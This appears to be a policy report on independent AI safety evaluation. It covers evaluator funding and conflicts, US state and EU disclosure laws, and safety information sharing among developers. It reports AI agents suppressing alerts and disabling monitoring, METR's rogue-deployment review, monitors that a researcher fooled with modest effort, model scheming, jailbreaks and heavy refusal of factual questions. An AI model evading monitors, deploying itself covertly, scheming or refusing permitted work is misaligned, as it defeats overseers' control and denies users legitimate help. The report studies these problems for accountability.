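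Such a board would need to do more than issue licences. Auditors in Gujarat had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing false reports, but they filed them anyway because hardly anybody checked the readings. State registration of AI auditors would have the same weakness if officials verified qualifications but never repeated any of the audit work.

A board can also enforce the wrong rules. Even honest, well-supervised reviewers are of little help if the law only requires them to check a minor risk. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, Miranda Bogen and two co-authors warn that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. They cite New York City's 2021 requirement for audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

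### Who pays today

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it model access and tokens to run its tests. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It also planned to use its own money for embedded work at Anthropic.

Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question METR's independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties could influence a reviewer even without a fee. But METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, including that one of the company's public reports understated how fast its AI development was accelerating. This is some evidence against systematic leniency, though outsiders can't know what METR might have left out.

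An unpaid reviewer may also lack full control over its report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without pay under an agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary. METR approved the final text.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies share much larger business interests. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff on its Claude models. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). In March 2026, Accenture announced a security product that runs on Claude.

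Accenture also has a commercial interest in the rest of the AI industry. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that the firm expected its work with AI partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir to more than double in a year. A report that made companies nervous about using Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Faculty, the Accenture business leading the evaluation, would need strong protection from the rest of the firm to disregard that risk.

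Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. It said Anthropic would pay Accenture because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. However, changing who pays would not remove Accenture's interest in selling Claude.

Smaller commercial evaluators may have no joint venture to protect, but they sell their services to the developers they assess. They may need the fee more than Accenture does, and losing one client could put them out of business.

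### The evaluators' minimum conditions

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published a letter on embedded evaluation. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five requirements:

1. **Independence.** AI developers should not own or govern the reviewer or have other significant commercial business with it. The reviewer should accept no reward that depends on its findings. It should keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce any conflicts of interest.
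2. **Different viewpoints.** Each developer should embed several organisations with expertise in different risks, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. **Transparency.** Reviewers should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be limited in time and should protect only critical interests, such as security and intellectual property.
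4. **Protection from retaliation.** Reviewers should be safe from retaliatory lawsuits and confident that their funding will continue after an unflattering report.
5. **Access.** Reviewers should see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments can see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. They should also be able to speak to staff one-to-one.

Accenture's partnership with Anthropic fails the first condition because of the joint business group. The fee doesn't violate that condition, since the signatories rule out only payments that depend on the findings. But if a developer can decline to renew a contract after a harsh report, even a fixed fee depends on the findings in practice. The fourth condition addresses this problem, though the letter doesn't specify who should provide the money.

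Signatories include people from METR, SecureBio and Transluce, which could gain work if developers had to avoid large consulting firms. All of them signed in a personal capacity, and many other signatories, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, don't run evaluation companies. The Andersen scandal also shows that the case against reviewing an important business partner is strong, whoever makes it.

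### Other sources of money

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would both choose and pay the reviewers. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10–50 million per company, similar to what large US companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund and set eligibility rules. Reviewers who work with only one developer would have to rotate after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel.

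Pooling developers' payments makes retaliation less effective. Suppose five developers each pay $20 million into a fund, and one leaves after a bad report. The fund loses a fifth of its income. If it spreads the cut evenly, the reviewer who wrote the report loses a fifth of what the fund pays it. Under a direct contract, that reviewer could have lost everything it earned from the company.

But the developers could still agree to underfund every reviewer, and if the pool is voluntary, a company could stay out, saving its contribution and, more importantly, avoiding scrutiny. A legally required levy would solve this problem, as long as the companies paying it didn't control the spending.

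| Source | Who supports it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | Koivula and Tlaie; Anthropic | No single developer can cut off a critic | Developers may underfund it or refuse to join |
| Government | Anthropic, as an alternative to a pool | Reviewers don't need developers' money | Politicians may interfere or cut the budget |
| Insurers | Koivula and Tlaie, as a long-term incentive | An insurer pays if a review misses a danger | Insurers struggle to price rare disasters |
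| Philanthropy | METR, which takes no developer funding | Reviewers can refuse fees | Donations are unpredictable, and donors may have their own ties |

Anthropic first proposed state or pooled funding in a policy framework in June 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Anthropic's support is useful but hasn't yet produced a fund. Brundage and colleagues say alternatives to payment by the reviewed company urgently need exploring. They also want reviewers to be free from political influence, which would be difficult if a government both funded the work and chose who did it.

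Insurance has a promising precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, part of a system that now inspects products from cars to medical devices. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to want honest inspections. But boiler accidents usually happen separately, whereas a flaw in a widely used AI model could harm thousands of customers at once. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think insurance would also need strong liability laws, to give developers a reason to buy it.

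Philanthropy has paid for much of the independent work so far. Koivula and Tlaie consider it too small and unpredictable to support the whole field, though donations could supplement a levy. A single fund, whatever its source, could also favour one school of thought about which dangers matter. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight.

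### More money than reviewers

Money may soon be easier to find than qualified people. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, which would be at least $400 million a year between them if spent evenly. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a review at their lowest level of assurance costs $300,000–600,000, so $400 million could buy roughly 700 to 1,300 reviews a year. No existing group of reviewers could carry out nearly that many.

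METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI have six people each. If all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index hosted a team of six for each of the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover, they would need 216 embedded reviewers. Repeating a fifth of the work as back-checks might take about 40 more. The work would require rare expertise, and strict rules on shareholdings, past employment and other business would exclude some of the people who have it.

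Accenture can offer far more staff than any non-profit, but the business that supports those staff also gives it a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations could form consortia or subcontract work they lack the expertise for. For example, a non-profit could choose the tests and write the conclusions while a consulting firm's staff did much of the routine work and a third organisation repeated a random sample. The Gujarat results offer some support for this arrangement, because the same audit firms reported more honestly once the terms of their work changed. But those firms weren't also selling the factories' products, so the experiment can't show whether such terms would be enough for a reviewer with Accenture's conflict of interest.

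## Legal penalties for false or missing disclosures

A reviewer who finds a false safety disclosure can tell the public, but only a court or a regulator can penalize the developer. Three American states and the European Union now have AI safety disclosure laws that allow such penalties. Older laws against deceiving customers and investors also apply to AI developers, and could cost them more than the new state laws.

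### How a published policy becomes a duty

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

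California's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework, for example by giving outside experts four business days to test a new model after promising them 20 for every model. But if a framework says only that the developer "may" consult experts, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did, the developer doesn't break it by not consulting them. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The companies with the most precise frameworks are therefore the easiest to fine, which gives them a reason to remove numerical commitments.

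SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model helps cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a biological attack. A false claim about a chatbot's effect on teenagers' mental health would not be covered. But the ban does seem to cover a company's false attestation to a reviewer, because it isn't limited to published documents.

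The ban has an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, but its staff had misconfigured the test. The exception would probably protect the company if the staff had made the usual checks. But if a reviewer then points out the mistake and the company repeats the claim, it will struggle to show good faith. A reviewer can therefore make the ban easier to enforce even without legal powers.

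The table compares SB 53 with New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Who must disclose | Who must check | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | Nobody outside the company | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
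| New York RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Nobody outside the company | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California | An independent auditor, every year | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | The same as New York |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Outside evaluators if the provider signed the code's safety chapter, with two exceptions | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

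California and New York require large developers to describe their approach to outside assessment and to report how far outsiders were involved with each new model, but neither state requires an outside assessment.

The state laws ban all frontier developers from making misleading statements, but the fines apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up that has trained a frontier model but earns little could break the ban without facing these fines.

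A developer could also probably keep many near misses to itself without breaking the incident reporting rules. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, changes to the bill included narrowing some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

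### Required checks in Illinois and Europe

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor must check whether a company complied with the law's main disclosure rules, which include the ban on misleading statements. The company must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may pay the auditor but can't tie the fee to the result.

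Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so a court might have to decide whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify a firm.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself, and DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. Legislators exempted unredacted reports held by officials from public-records requests, so they seem to have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps by subpoena. Until officials obtain the full report, the attorney general would have to decide whether to sue using a copy redacted by the possible defendant.

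A developer that skips its first audit faces a fine of at most $1 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a review at their second level of assurance costs at least that much. An audit of compliance alone may be cheaper, but a company that expected an embarrassing result might still prefer the fine.

In Europe, companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if it shows that the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model. It can also skip this if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the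 risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are reasonable, since retesting every minor update would waste scarce expertise. But under the first, the company's own assessment determines whether an outsider checks it. The second could become common because the field has only a few dozen evaluators. Signing the code is also voluntary, and Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

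The European Commission can also fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, or for refusing it access to a model. The state laws give officials no comparable right to test a model.

### Penalty ceilings and revenue

The table shows the maximum fines for companies of different sizes. The last row uses the 2024 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

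| Annual revenue | Time to take in $1 million | Highest EU fine |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 17.5 hours | €15 million |
| $20 billion | 26 minutes | $600 million |
| $350 billion (Alphabet) | 90 seconds | $10.5 billion |

Suppose the $20 billion developer skips a test to launch a model a week early, and this raises its sales for that week by 5%, or about $19 million. A single $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state were certain to find out, but a $600 million fine would if the chance of detection were above roughly 3%. An attorney general could try to count several violations, but the fines would exceed the gain only if there were at least 20 violations in California, or eight in New York or Illinois, where later violations carry fines of up to $3 million each. The EU figures are also maximums, and the Commission can impose a much smaller fine.

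According to the Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York lowered its limits from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Even the old limits would have been small for the largest developers.

The state laws may still have some effect, because a company with government contracts or nervous investors has other reasons to avoid a public finding that it lied. But in all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a rival that lost business to a dishonest competitor can't.

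### Bills on verifiers and auditors

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a legal defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let the public report auditors' misconduct.

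Unlike the disclosure laws in California and New York, SB 813 gives developers a strong reason to seek third-party verification. But if they can choose among competing certifiers, they have an even stronger reason to choose a lenient one, because the certificate would also protect them in court. The register in AB 1405 would help people avoid auditors with a bad record, but only if somebody discovers and reports the bad audits.

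Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with other sponsors, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would let a new under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a company that didn't comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

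Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill, including the power to revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves unreliable. But it wants the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. This gap in the bill is serious because most of the problems a reviewer finds will fall short of an imminent catastrophe.

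Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* in mid-September that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Another part of that package would override, for three years unless Congress renewed it, state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general consumer-protection laws, so they could still sue a developer for deceiving the public.

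### A voluntary accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has less legal force than any of these laws. According to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson described its commitments as voluntary, and President Trump called it "morally" binding. The signatories later agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December, a year before Illinois will require one. But the accord sets no fine for a company that dismisses its auditor after a bad report.

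A company that voluntarily signs a verification agreement could still face legal penalties for falsely claiming to comply with it. If the company told customers that an auditor had confirmed its safeguards, and no auditor had, regulators could treat the claim as false advertising.

### Deceiving customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. Under its long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A developer could break this rule by advertising that its agent always asks before deleting files when its own tests showed otherwise, even if the advertisement never mentioned catastrophic risk.

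The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order against the company and then seek fines for violations. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of a 2012 privacy order. A similar order against an AI developer could make its marketing claims binding for decades.

CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the FTC confirmed on 30 September that it had opened an investigation in the summer. In October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wants marketing materials and documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and reportedly plans to question top executives. FTC staff can compare the marketing materials with the safety documents to see whether the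 companies told customers something that their own records contradicted. The subpoenas don't mean that the FTC has found a violation.

States have similar laws. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state argues that the break-in at Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing.

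OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) described the complaint.

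California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted one for each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, which the trial judge had set at $1,250 per violation.

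Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June. The claims include deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

Developers can also sue under the federal Lanham Act if a competitor's false advertising has cost them sales. A developer that ran safety tests could in theory sue one that advertised the same tests without running them. It would have to prove that the claim was false, which is difficult without access to the competitor's records, and that it lost customers because of the claim.

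### Deceiving investors

US securities law bans false statements and half-truths about facts that matter to people buying or selling shares. It applies to private companies raising money as well as listed ones. Suppose a developer tells investors that outside reviewers found no serious flaws in its model, when they found three. If the truth comes out and the shares fall, investors may be able to recover their losses. They would usually have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused their loss.

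Securities fraud law fills a gap in the state AI laws, which don't count a fall in the value of shares as property damage. But it does little when a developer discloses nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, only over one that makes another statement misleading. A developer that says nothing about its tests therefore faces less legal risk than one that reports only the good results, unless another rule requires disclosure.

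Courts tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague statements such as "we take safety seriously", because reasonable investors don't rely on them. It is much easier to hold a company liable for a specific statement that turns out to be false, such as "Version 4.1 bypasses restrictions in fewer than 1% of tasks". The precise statements that are most useful to reviewers therefore carry the most legal risk for the company.

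### When honesty is risky

Penalties for false statements can make honest companies say less. One objection in the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on LessWrong, an online forum, is that developers will avoid talking about catastrophic risk because silence is safer. Large developers can't avoid it completely, since state laws require them to publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. They can still drop anything the laws don't require, such as candid blog posts or the results of optional tests. But a possible $1 million fine, with an exception for reasonable mistakes, is unlikely to stop a company with billions in revenue from discussing these risks.

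Lawsuits like California's are more likely to have that effect. The state's figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK. The Associated Press reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A rival with worse monitoring would have found fewer incidents and given the state less to cite, so its lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to monitor less closely. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so a company can't assume that withholding information will protect it.

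Confidential filing is one proposed remedy, and the state laws already use it. Large developers send officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests, so a developer can admit a weakness without telling customers or rivals. Filing confidentially doesn't give the developer immunity, though, since New York's AI office can pass the summaries to other agencies and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

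This candour comes with less public disclosure. The Assembly analysis shows that SB 53 would originally have required companies to publish their assessments of internal models. Officials now get only a summary, and neither California nor New York requires anyone to audit it. A company could leave out its worst findings, and its own employees would be the people most likely to notice.

A safe harbour offers more protection, because it shields a company from liability if the company meets certain conditions. US securities law has had one for forecasts since 1995. It protects listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if the companies labelled them as forecasts and gave meaningful warnings. An AI version might cover the statement "we expect our monitor to catch most misbehaviour", but not a false claim that the monitor caught 95% of it in tests. Critics of the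 securities rule say it encourages long lists of standard warnings, which protect companies but give investors little information.

SB 813's defence for certified developers is much broader, because it would protect them against claims over the harm itself. Miranda Bogen and her co-authors warn that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than the public. That warning applies especially to this defence, because a reviewer's failure to find a flaw could make an injured person's case harder.

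A narrower rule could protect the report but not the conduct it describes, much as aviation regulators give immunity for some reports. If a developer promptly disclosed that an agent had escaped, the state couldn't use the disclosure to fine the developer for an earlier, mistaken statement, but could still act against inadequate safeguards. The developer would lose the protection if it left out something important. To enforce that condition, someone would have to be able to check whether the disclosure was complete, as METR and Redwood did when they noticed gaps in OpenAI's transcripts.

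Employees could help expose false or missing disclosures, but their legal protection depends on whom they tell. California and Illinois ban retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. The bans don't cover reports to outside reviewers, so they protect an employee who tells the attorney general about a missing incident report but not one who tells METR.

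## Sharing safety information among competing developers

When a developer discovers a new way past its own model's safeguards, the same method may well work on its rivals' models. Rivals can check a warning about it better than most regulators can, because they can try the attack on their own models. Some competing developers now exchange such warnings, and a few have tested each other's models or given confidential evidence to the same reviewer. They have learned more about each other's models this way than about how carefully each company works.

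### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists the three categories of information the agreement covers. The last column gives possible ways for a company to check a report it receives.

| Category | Examples | How a recipient could check |
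|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | Try the attack on its own model |
| Threats of unauthorised access or manipulation | Likely attackers, signs of an intrusion | Search its own logs for the same signs |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons or hacking, acting autonomously | Difficult without access to the other company's model |

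The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the companies taking part in May 2026. It mentions no independent check on what members share. The other five companies could soon expose a false report of a jailbreak by trying it themselves. But they couldn't tell a member that found ten jailbreaks and reported two from one that had found only two.

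Members may use the information they receive only to make AI safer or more secure, and only for nine purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. This rule is hard to enforce because permitted and prohibited uses might begin with the same experiment. For example, if one company reports that a certain way of prompting brings out a model's hacking skills, another can use the method to test its own model for danger or to build a better coding product.

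The Forum kept the categories narrow so that the people who fix problems would get information they can act on. The agreement therefore doesn't cover how long a company tested a model or whether it followed its own safety framework, so a developer can't use the Forum to find out whether a rival skipped tests.

The Forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from the incident reports that companies must file with governments. It argues that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to a legal duty to report. That is probably true, and the Forum reasonably suggests voluntary channels for near misses that fall below the legal threshold, though the public may then never hear about them.

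After a year, the Frontier Model Forum called the results promising and said that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no examples or numbers. It could publish some numbers without helping an attacker, such as how many reports members exchanged, how many of the flaws recipients reproduced, and how long repairs took.

Some members also cooperate more directly. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

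### Testing a rival's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Each used the other's public API, the interface outside programmers use to access a model, and relaxed some of its own safety filters for the other. They exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August.

Anthropic ran the same tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the most labour-intensive part, a version of Claude simulated users with unusual or harmful requests, and another Claude scored about 1,250 long conversations, usually with the tested model's identity hidden. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) is the source for the first two rows of the table, and OpenAI's parallel report (2025) is the source for the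 other four.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied; Claude Opus 4 resisted more; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most cautious |
| Flattering users or agreeing too readily | Every model except o3 had some trouble |
| Obeying the developer over the user | The Claude models did about as well as OpenAI's best, or slightly better |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
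| Answering factual questions | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made up more answers |
| Scheming | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did it least |

Anthropic found that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned, though all of them behaved in worrying ways in some simulated situations. OpenAI said the results supported its finding that models trained to reason at length tended to be safer.

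Both companies warned against precise comparisons between their models. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using software tools in about 6% of conversations. Other tests put the testing company's own models at a disadvantage, because OpenAI had written some of its prompts to exploit weaknesses in its own models and Anthropic had designed some of its scenarios around Claude's known problems.

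In Brundage and colleagues' terms, this was mostly evaluation. The companies learned how each other's models behaved, but they didn't set out to verify particular claims in each other's system cards, and they didn't examine training, internal use or release decisions. Their incentives were also mixed, because a competitor has good reason to look hard for flaws but also a reason to be gentle with a company that is about to publish a report on the competitor's own models. In this case, each company published unflattering results about both the other's models and its own.

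The results were also less useful because all the models were already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports came out. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have avoided testing unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

OpenAI wrote that better shared software would make future rounds easier. Anthropic expected joint exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. It preferred to publish its tests so that anyone could run them. Felstead still used the 2025 exercise as his example when he wrote about cooperation between developers in March 2026.

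### One reviewer for four companies

A reviewer trusted by several companies can look at evidence that none of them would show a rival. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.
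2. Each also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was advancing.
3. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources, and wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote a joint public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

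METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents couldn't have made it very hard to shut down, but METR expected them to gain that ability within months.

Some of the evidence for this was much firmer than the rest. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR measured the models' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also learned enough about the models' designs to conclude that none of them could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing the steps down. But it relied on the companies' word that they hadn't deliberately trained this written reasoning to look legible. If a company had, its model might write reassuring steps that didn't reflect what it was doing.

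METR checked monitoring most directly at Anthropic, in a separate project that it included in the report. One of its researchers spent weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. METR did no comparable test at the other three companies, so its view of their monitoring depended more on what they reported.

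METR reviewed the companies as a whole rather than a single model before its release, and tentatively planned to repeat the review in late 2026. Regular reviews like this can cover models that a company uses only internally.

### What joint results hide

METR tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' safety or capabilities. It let the companies remove or anonymise confidential details, and noted a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies could also withdraw without public notice at any point before approving the use of their information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out after seeing its private report.

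Not knowing which company a finding describes matters little when the finding applies to all four, such as that their agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, but it matters a lot when the companies differ. METR found that monitoring systems were of "variable quality", for example, and a customer of one of the four can't tell whether its supplier's system is good or bad.

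Suppose four companies' monitors catch 95%, 90%, 85% and 30% of planted misbehaviour, and a joint report gives only the average, 75%. The report makes the first three companies look worse than they are and the fourth look better. If the fourth company leaves without anyone knowing, the average rises to 90% and the industry appears to have no serious problem.

The reviewer could instead report that one of the four companies, left unnamed, caught less than half. Customers would then have reason to suspect all four, and each of the three better companies would have reason to publish its score. This would work only if the reviewer were free to confirm those scores.

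Companies have understandable reasons for wanting anonymity. Publishing a weakness under a company's name could help attackers, scare customers or give a state attorney general evidence for a lawsuit, while a rival that hadn't taken part would avoid these risks. A company that expected to come last would probably refuse to join a ranking, and METR couldn't force it to take part. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced both the silent exit option and how hard it resisted redactions. It said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

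Averages also reveal more to the participants than to the public. In the example, the company at 90% can subtract its score from the total of 300% and work out that the other three average 70%. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's score exactly. Until 2023, US competition authorities had guidelines that protected some surveys of hospital prices and wages if a third party ran them, the data were over three months old, and at least five hospitals contributed to each figure. A pool of four AI companies would have been too small to meet that last condition.

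### Which exchanges antitrust law puts at risk

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The table applies the distinctions from Felstead and from a law firm's note in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

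| What rivals share or agree | Likely concern |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, attackers' methods and defences | Low, if they leave out commercial information |
| Common safety standards | A standard could limit product designs or shut out smaller firms |
| Results for unreleased models | Rivals learn what each company's next product can do |
| Release dates and training budgets | Rivals could use them to avoid competing |
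| A joint pause in development | A court could treat it as an agreement to limit output |

A promise that depends on a rival can also violate competition law. Felstead cites OpenAI's Charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead. Merely stopping might count as OpenAI's own decision, but helping would require the rival's consent, and a court could see that as an agreement to restrict output.

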